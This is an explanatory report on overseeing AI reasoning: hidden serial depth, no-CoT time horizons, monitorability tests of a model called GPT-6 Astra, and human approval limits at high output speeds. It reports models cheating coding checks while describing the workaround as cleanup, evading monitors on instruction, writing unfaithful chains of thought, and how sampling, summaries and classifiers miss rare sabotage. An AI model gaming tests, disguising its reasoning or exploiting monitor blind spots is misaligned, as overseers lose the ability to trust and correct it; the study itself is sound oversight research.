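Redwood Research still classifies DiffusionGemma as deep because no training tied its vectors to human language. Redwood also doubts that methods for interpreting such vectors will keep working on larger models. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or a large amount of reinforcement learning could make the vectors much more opaque. The lower figure therefore rests on experiments with one trained model, which a developer would have to repeat for each new one. The higher figure describes what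 the architecture permits regardless of training, so it is the safer guide when deciding which architecture to build. The experiments are better evidence for deciding how far to trust DiffusionGemma itself.

### Total depth and opaque depth

Wang and colleagues write that feeding back the top-layer vector in the full-bandwidth transformer from the previous section adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless treat the design as one of the most worrying. Both are right, because the feedback leaves the total depth unchanged but lets the whole chain bypass the written tokens.

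| 100 layers, 10,000 tokens | Total serial depth | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | up to 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 |

The full-bandwidth model still writes ordinary words at every step, but a written token limits hidden reasoning only if that reasoning has no way to bypass the token.

### Is a limit in the thousands low enough?

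Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute, who co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, doubts that limits of this size mean much. According to the Astra post, he asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument, and their shared view was that a limit on depth gives little assurance unless it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

Complexity theory supports him. A parallel method that needs (log₂ *n*)³ rounds for an input of *n* symbols takes only about 8,000 rounds when *n* is a million. Ignoring constant factors, a circuit with thousands of steps has enough depth for a wide range of problems, including finding paths through graphs and solving systems of linear equations.

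Researchers are also far from being able to prove that a problem needs great depth. Bathie and Williams, in *Towards Stronger Depth Lower Bounds*, give the best known lower bound on depth for any explicit problem in NP as about 3 log₂ *n*, for circuits of AND and OR gates with free negation. For a million input bits, that is about 60 steps. Gemma 3 27B's serial depth has an upper bound of 11,662 steps, and each step operates on entire numbers instead of single bits. So no known theorem shows that a particular harmful plan is too long for one pass of a current model.

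The claim that today's models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks rests mainly on experiments. Kurtulush found that models do far worse on difficult mathematics when they have to answer immediately. Their layers might in principle be enough for many of these problems, so better training could narrow the gap without adding layers, which would leave NLS depth unchanged.

What a fixed threshold for acceptable depth permits also depends on how serial operations are counted. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words. He counts about 400 operations for one pass of GPT-3, which would allow 250 loops. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, so Redwood's formula gives it a depth of 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. By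 that count, the same threshold allows only 12 loops.

Irving's objection is therefore a strong argument against treating a depth limit as a guarantee, but comparing the depths of different designs can still be useful. If a new model has 1,000 times the opaque depth of its predecessor, we can infer little from the predecessor about what the new one can work out unseen. The Astra post guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth couldn't devise a robust way of faking tool use, but that one with 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might. If so, the safety margin is about one order of magnitude, much less than the increase in depth from moving to latent reasoning.

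### Possible depth and depth in use

An upper bound on opaque depth is cautious because the true depth can't be higher, but it may greatly exaggerate how much reasoning a model can do unseen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because it repeats a simple normalisation many times in every layer. Redwood Research counts 12,200 steps for this across the model's 61 layers. Each of these operations works on 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't hide a plan. Kimi-K3 is a harder case because its extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth in ordinary layers.

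A trained model may also leave most of its available depth unused. The full-bandwidth models could chain feedback over hundreds of tokens, but as the previous section described, three parallel passes reproduced almost all of their most likely next tokens. A high bound shows that long hidden reasoning is possible, but finding out whether it happens requires experiments on the trained model.

Serial depth also doesn't measure parallel work, and a single pass over a long context can do a great deal of it without writing any of it down. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation that AI systems can do together without exchanging readable text. If 1,000 latent reasoners worked in parallel and sent each other vectors instead of words, their combined depth might be no greater than that of one such model running for the same time, but they could do about 1,000 times as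 much hidden work.

These limitations make opaque depth more useful as a warning sign than as proof of safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence of how their designs affect monitoring. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret could state its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, counting both the same way.

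Such a figure would help with GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that remain unclear. OpenAI has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. At the usual rate of growth, depth would take three to six years to increase that much.

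## How much do current models work out without writing it down?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that GPT-6 Astra, when it has to answer at once, solves about half of the competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30 minutes. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent time is under four minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes the estimate, also reports that Astra's chains of thought give monitors less information. But Astra couldn't hide its reasoning when OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that take it thousands of tokens to solve.

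### Measuring a no-CoT time horizon

A no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time of problems that a model gets right half the time when it must answer with no chain of thought. Researchers measure it in four steps:

1. They collect problems with short answers and estimate how long each would take a person.
2. They make the model answer immediately and check that it wrote no reasoning first.
3. They fit a curve that shows how the chance of a right answer falls as the human time rises.
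4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵃ),

where *p* is the chance of a right answer, *t* the human time, *h* the horizon, and *a* a number that sets how steeply the curve falls. If the horizon is 4 minutes and *a* is 1, the model gets 20% of 16-minute problems right. If *a* is 0.5, it gets 33% of them right.

The human times are often rough. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American school competition, and did not time any students. A "four-minute problem" is one that Claude estimated would take such a student four minutes.

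Contamination is another difficulty, because a model may remember the answer to a problem if both were in its training data. Greenblatt found strong signs of this in well-known collections such as MATH and past AIME papers. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of these problems right and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, whereas a model that works out its answers should do worse on the hard ones. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 easier problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. On these, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

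### Repeated questions and filler

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's 907 problems without writing out any reasoning, compared with 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Repeating the question five times in the prompt raised the score without reasoning to 51%. So did counting from 1 to 300 after the question. With the question repeated, the model solved about half of the three- to four-minute problems, including one that asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

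The gains were larger on arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Question once, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

Both methods give the model extra positions to compute at, like the dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. These positions add width but no serial depth. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that filler placed before the question wouldn't help, because no position can attend to later text. The content of the filler hardly matters, since rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

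Pfau and colleagues discuss Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show a measurable gain in Greenblatt's experiments, so the ability went unnoticed for well over a year. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the question multiplies the time horizon by about 1.3 for models that can use the repetition. It is unclear from these results whether the extra token positions help with anything besides arithmetic, since even the word problems involve a lot of it.

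### Astra's 30.9 minutes

On competition mathematics, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), puts the earlier pace at roughly one doubling a year, so Astra's increase equals about three years of progress at that rate. AISI had only a short time for testing and warned that contamination may have inflated its estimate.

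*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an independent study, mostly showed how hard the horizon has become to measure. It tested Astra on 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. For the 31 benchmarks with the shortest answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, but the fitted curve was nearly flat. The curve implied that Astra would solve 35% of problems that take a person 25 hours, and would reach 80% only on problems that take a person a minute or less.

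*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail them completely, to get a more sensible curve. This lowers the estimated horizon to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gives 9 minutes instead. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that the assumed zeros are not well justified and that Astra may not have a well-defined horizon.

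The objection is a good one, because Astra's ability varies enormously between tasks. On the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the horizon ranges from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. The median is two to three minutes. Raw accuracy, in per cent, avoids the problem of fitting a curve:

| Test, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
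|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Filler also helps Astra more than it helped Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics. Counting to 500 after the question added 12 points. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points.

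Subramani wrote new questions that require several facts in sequence. In one series, the model must identify an airport named after an inventor, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The airport becomes harder to identify with each row of the table.

| How the question identifies the airport | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
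| It serves the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" also replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Across 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts each, Astra never did worse than Sol. By Subramani's rough summary, Astra manages four or five such steps and Sol two or three. The questions also show the limits of the 30-minute figure. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes even the questions Astra often gets wrong.

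### How could a modest change in depth accompany so large a rise?

According to OpenAI, Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. Several explanations fit the evidence, and more than one may be true.

Contamination may have inflated AISI's number, but it can't explain the results on questions that Subramani had just made up. It also can't explain the results of an experiment in Maarten Baert's *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026). Baert generated random lists of small calculations, each of which used earlier results, and asked models for only the final value. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Part of this lead came from shortcuts, because Astra could predict the result of some long lists without doing every step. On new versions designed to prevent such shortcuts, Astra still led every other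 model by a factor of about three.

Greater depth alone might account for the 8.6-fold rise in the no-CoT time horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, so an 8.6-fold rise would take about 2.3 times as many. Astra could be that much deeper than Sol if Sol is shallower than GPT-4. However, according to the post, the estimate comes from experiments with several confounders, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

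A time horizon can also make an improvement look larger than it is. If the curve is about as steep as the one that includes the imaginary benchmarks (*a* ≈ 0.55), multiplying the horizon by 8.6 is equivalent to raising accuracy from 50% to 77% on problems of a fixed length, which is a big improvement but sounds less like a new kind of ability.

Astra may use its layers better. A problem that takes a person 30 minutes doesn't necessarily need 30 minutes' worth of sequential steps, since a model can do some of the work in parallel. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with permutations, about five extra layers doubled the length of the list a model could handle. A model that learned to merge steps in this way could do much more without extra depth. Subramani objects that OpenAI's appeal to greater intelligence explains nothing until someone identifies the mechanism.

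The looping that The Information reported could be such a mechanism. Suppose an ordinary model works out in layer 50 which city a question is about, but the fact about that city's airport is stored in layer 30. The model has already passed that layer, so it can't look up the airport. If it runs its layers again, it can do so on the second run, and it can carry a whole vector into that run instead of a single token. This would help with chains of facts even if the total depth were no greater than in an ordinary model. The results made Subramani take this hypothesis more seriously, but they don't test it directly.

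Baert suggests the loops might also share a cache, which would let Astra carry unwritten results from token to token. OpenAI has not published how Astra's cache works. A reader replied that if the loops did share a cache, OpenAI's statements about depth would be close to lies.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's evidence for this is indirect: it found that this control rose together with the ability to answer without a chain of thought, but the two could have risen for different reasons. A better test, which OpenAI has not published, would use newly written questions to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops.

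### Three kinds of monitorability test

Monitorability is how well an observer can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or actions. OpenAI measures it with tests from Guan and colleagues (2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
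- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solution paths, such as one that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test uses a property of the result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its way past the checks. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score depends on how many real cases the monitor detects and how many innocent ones it clears. A monitor that flags every case clears none of the innocent ones, so it scores zero. OpenAI repeats the tests with the monitor seeing only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

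### Astra under ordinary conditions

When nobody encouraged the models to evade monitoring, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to shorter chains that omit or weaken the evidence, including more chains that are empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closes at longer lengths. In three of the test environments, it largely disappears when both models' chains are long and equal in length, but it remains in two others.

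Comparing chains of equal length helps find the cause, but it understates the practical problem because users choose an effort setting rather than a length. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

Wording explains a smaller part of the fall. In coding tasks where a model can pass the checks only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models, though people can usually understand it.

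Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In two environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In a third, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

In tests, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the company's concerns rest largely on such tests, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

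### Can a model hide reasoning that it has to write down?

OpenAI tested the argument that long reasoning has to show up in the text. It gave each model a software task and a secret side task, which was to solve a mathematics problem and deliver the answer without a monitor noticing. Each problem took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't do them without writing out its reasoning.

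Neither model solved the problems without being detected. Sol almost completely failed at some problems that it could usually solve when they were its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its chain of thought and actions detected the mathematics every time.

This is good evidence that Astra can't yet disguise long calculations as ordinary text. But the test was easy for the monitor, which was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and mathematics stands out in a software project. Reasoning about how to sabotage a program would stand out less, because it looks much like reasoning about how to repair it. The test also doesn't rule out a model writing down only the harmless parts of a plan, such as how a server works.

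### Necessary text can still be misleading

A chain of thought is necessary if the model can't reach its answer without it, and faithful if it gives the real reasons for the answer. The experiments by He and colleagues tested necessity by erasing finished chains. Intervention tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, because the researchers know what they changed and can check whether the chain reflects it.

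Astra's gap remained in two environments, one concerning destructive actions and the other patients' opinions in health queries. In both, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

Suppose that adding a patient's opinion to a prompt raises the share of answers that agree with it from 40% to 60%. Every chain of thought might still cite only symptoms and test results. The model may need that text to weigh the symptoms, and each sentence may be true, but the text would not show the opinion's influence. A reader could detect that influence only by comparing many answers with and without the opinion, not by reading a single chain.

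A model's written reasoning can also be unnecessary for its answer and unfaithful to how it reached that answer. In one example from the system card, Astra had instructions not to think about a history question in its chain of thought. It described a ceramic mug and sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered the question correctly.

The mathematics test gives an overseer some evidence that a model can't do thousands of tokens' worth of reasoning without leaving traces, but it doesn't show that the traces explain why the model chose one action over another.

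### Reading internal states

If the text leaves out what matters, overseers can try to read the model's internal vectors, which some tools translate into sentences. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use internal activity, but it is uncertain whether this and its other efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models become more capable. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote in September that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

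A translation of internal activity can be unfaithful too, by leaving out a reason that mattered or producing a plausible sentence that doesn't match the computation. Questions like Subramani's would make a useful test because the intermediate facts are known in advance. If Astra answers the airport question correctly without writing anything, a good tool should identify the city and the inventor before the answer appears. Researchers could then alter the vectors that seem to represent the city and see whether the answer changes to match. Hidden motives are harder to test this way because researchers usually don't know in advance what the tool should find.

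## Can people follow systems that reason faster than they read?

People can't read everything that even one current model writes. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 18 times faster than a person reads, and the fastest services write more than 100 times faster. People can still oversee such systems by checking a small number of consequential actions, but they check poorly when a system asks them to approve every step.

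### What limits the speed of one chain of thought

A model generates one token at a time, so its reasoning speed is limited by how fast its hardware can complete one pass after another. In each pass, the hardware must read the parameters from memory, do the arithmetic layer by layer, and move intermediate results between chips.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 60 layers, stored at 16 bits per number, which fills 200 gigabytes. Suppose that eight chips each hold an eighth of it, read 4 terabytes per second and perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. One pass then involves the following:

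- Each chip reads its 25 gigabytes of parameters in 6.25 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic, 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, takes the eight chips only 0.025 milliseconds.
- If the chips exchange results twice per layer and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds.

This comes to about 7.5 milliseconds per token, or 134 tokens per second. With ten times as many chips, reading takes a tenth of the time but the exchanges take just as long, so the speed rises only about fourfold, to 550 tokens per second.

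In this example the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so providers run many users' texts through the model in one batch. The chips read the parameters once and apply them to one token from each text, so a pass for 100 texts takes hardly longer than a pass for one. Throughput, the total output of the hardware, rises to about 13,000 tokens per second, but each text still grows by only about 134 tokens per second. Very large batches slow each text down, because the chips also have to read every text's KV cache. Batching therefore gives an overseer more reasoners to watch without making any of them faster.

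### Clock speed and thinking speed

Synapses in the brain fire up to about 100 times per second, and the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the time when Nvidia's H100 was its newest AI chip, explains why this difference doesn't mean that AI systems think millions of times faster than people.

A clock tick is far too short for any useful step of a language model. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the hardware efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in a row, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens per second. The post also estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, enough to run the language models of the time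 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. It concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection could run a network about a million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimated that doing this for GPT-3.5 would take about 300,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another reader objected that signals take time to cross that much silicon, and that later layers still have to wait for earlier ones. Others argued that it is more useful to compare how long a whole task takes, and that AI systems usually finish far sooner than people once they can do the task.

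The post is right about clock speed, but the limit of 50 tokens per second did not last. That figure assumes the operator wants to use the chips efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 steps take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if nothing else took time. The comparison with the brain matters little for oversight, because a person can't use the brain's spare capacity to read faster.

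### How fast models write in late 2026

Leading models write about 50 to 100 tokens per second on ordinary services. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives speeds of 55 to 69 for Anthropic's September model across five effort settings, and the setting with the most reasoning is the fastest. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84 for a faster, more expensive version of Astra, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's model.

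Models write much faster on specialised hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that a smaller model had already passed 1,000 tokens per second in February.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Compared with a reader at 5.6 tokens per second |
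|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 to 69 | 10 to 12 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 14 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 15 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 135 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | more than 1,000 | more than 180 times |

Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that larger models respond more slowly because they need more computation and data movement. Cerebras credits its speed to the unusually large memory on its chip, which shortens the slowest step in the example above.

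Ordinary AI chips are catching up. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Astra runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but does not give the speed in tokens. In August, only selected customers could use Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* now lists it for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, including in Codex on eligible plans.

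Because faster inference still costs more, much of the work that isn't urgent will probably keep running at ordinary speeds. For example, the fast mode in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token.

Speculative decoding also raises speed, by getting several tokens from one pass of the large model. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens. Because the draft already exists, the large model can check all of its tokens at once, just as it reads a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With the usual acceptance rule, every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

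If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

tokens per pass. For drafts of four tokens, this is 3.4 when *a* is 0.8 and 1.9 when *a* is 0.5. If writing the draft takes a fifth as long as a pass of the large model, the real speedups are about 2.8 and 1.6. Predictable text therefore gains most, and the method helps little at a step that the small model can't guess. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an optional module for speculative decoding, which increases its size from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters.

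### The overseer's arithmetic

If four tokens make three words, a person who reads 250 words per minute reads about 333 tokens per minute, or 5.6 per second. The table shows how much of a system's output one person could read if they never stopped.

| System | Tokens per second | Share one person can read |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at 100 tokens per second | 100 | 5.6% |
| One agent at 750 | 750 | 0.7% |
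| 50 agents at 100 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 50 agents at 750 | 37,500 | 0.015% |

Fifty agents that each write 100 tokens per second produce 144 million tokens in an eight-hour day. One person would need 900 working days to read them all.

Real agents take breaks from writing. If they spend nine tenths of their time waiting for tools, one person can read about 1% of what the 50 agents write. But 250 words per minute, a reasonable pace for ordinary prose, is far too fast for checking a program or a proof. Hiring more readers helps only in proportion to their number, and each sees only part of the work.

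### When people and experiments set the pace

A faster model doesn't speed up the people, tools and experiments it depends on. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes the effect. If a share *f* of a task's time goes to a part that becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. However fast that part gets, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*).

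OpenAI's researchers often start experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to shorten this loop enough to fit several rounds into a working day. Whether it can depends on which steps take up the time overnight. The table assumes a ten-hour loop and a model that becomes 14 times faster.

| Time the model spends writing | Time for everything else | New length of the loop | Speedup |
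|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour 39 minutes | 6.1 times |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours 21 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours 9 minutes | 1.2 times |

Faster reasoning barely speeds up a loop that consists mostly of training runs or laboratory work. Developers can also speed up the other parts. For example, OpenAI updated the software through which Astra operates a computer, and says that this update and the model's efficiency together made tasks on one web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times faster.

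The same law applies to human approval. Suppose an agent works for two minutes, asks for permission, and waits 30 seconds while a person decides. The person is busy a fifth of the time and could look after five such agents. If the model becomes eight times faster and all the agent's work is writing, it works for only 15 seconds between requests. The full cycle is only 3.3 times faster, and the person now spends two thirds of the time on one agent.

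A company that buys faster models has to hire more approvers, leave its agents waiting, or ask for approval less often. Approvers can also answer faster by reading less.

### What happens when people approve every step

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots missed problems that the system hadn't flagged, or followed wrong prompts. They made errors about 55% of the time when the information needed to notice the problem was in front of them.

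Coding agents now provide similar evidence from everyday office work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

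A test with commands known to be dangerous is much more informative. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse over time.

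Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since its product does more work when it doesn't wait for people. The testers may also have been less careful than people are with their own files. But dangerous commands are probably rarer in real use than in the test, which would make it even harder to stay alert. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is also large enough that such problems could shrink it considerably without eliminating it.

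Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each one explains what the agent is trying to do. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may just have wanted something different.

People approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier.

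Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption shows only that the user noticed something, so these figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans, though it remained optional for large companies and for developers who use the model through cloud services. In this mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. The coding company Cursor introduced a similar feature for the same reason. Its employees Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

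### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
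- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It doesn't require anyone to read all the output or approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

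These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A coding agent at an ordinary software company is usually in neither group, so Article 14 won't cover most of the agents in the examples above.

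Where the law does apply, speed will make some of its requirements hard to meet. A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, and awareness of automation bias may not help a person much after they have already answered 50 requests. The World Economic Forum article similarly objects that even if the law guarantees that a person is able to intervene, it can't guarantee that they still know when to.

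### Fewer and better decisions for people

Overseers don't have to follow every thought, because most thoughts do no harm unless they lead to an action. An agent may write 50,000 tokens about a program and then change one file. If someone can undo the change, a mistake does little harm. OpenAI's engineers, for example, use Ultrafast to investigate failures. The model reads the logs and helps prepare a fix, while the engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment.

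Asking for approval only before irreversible actions gives a person more time to review each one. Suppose 50 agents each run 60 commands per hour. A person who checked all 3,000 would have 1.2 seconds for each. If 1% of the commands are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, a person checking only the irreversible ones would have two minutes for each. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes a similar rule. He runs three or four agents without approving their steps, but personally reviews work that affects other teams.

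Deciding in advance which actions are irreversible is difficult. Copying customer records into a new file looks harmless, but may expose the records if another program publishes everything in the file's folder. An agent can also do damage through many small changes, each reversible on its own. Two minutes may be too short for a person to judge an action that followed an hour of reasoning, unless they can check the result without following the reasoning.

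Isolation reduces the number of decisions further. An agent in a sandbox, a closed environment, can work at any speed without reaching important files or networks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. Agents also often need network access to be useful.

### Samples and summaries

A person who can read only a small share of the output can sample it at random. Random sampling tends to catch frequent problems but miss rare ones. If the person reads one passage in 900, as with the 50 agents above, and the output contains *m* bad passages, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (899/900)ᵐ.

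| Bad passages in the output | Chance that the reader sees at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,700 | 95% |

This assumes the reader recognises every bad passage. If readers recognised only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, reaching 95% would take about 20,000 bad passages. Sampling can therefore show that a model often cuts corners, but it will almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage.

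Summaries can cover all of an agent's reasoning, but they leave out most of the detail. One agent at 100 tokens per second writes 10,000 tokens in 100 seconds. To keep up, a reader needs a summary of at most about 420 words, which is enough for the main decisions and the reasons for them. With 50 such agents, the reader can take in only about eight words for each 10,000 tokens, little more than a headline.

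Another model has to write these summaries, and it may leave out the most important sentence. It also can't supply information missing from the original text, and Astra's chains of thought already give monitors less information than its predecessor's. Summaries work better when readers can open the full text behind any sentence and sometimes do.

### Monitors that call a person

AI monitors are fast enough to read everything, and the classifier in Anthropic's test shows that they can be far better than tired people at spotting dangerous commands. It still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. An agent that learned which commands got through could use them to cause harm, and a monitor built from a similar model might share the agent's blind spots.

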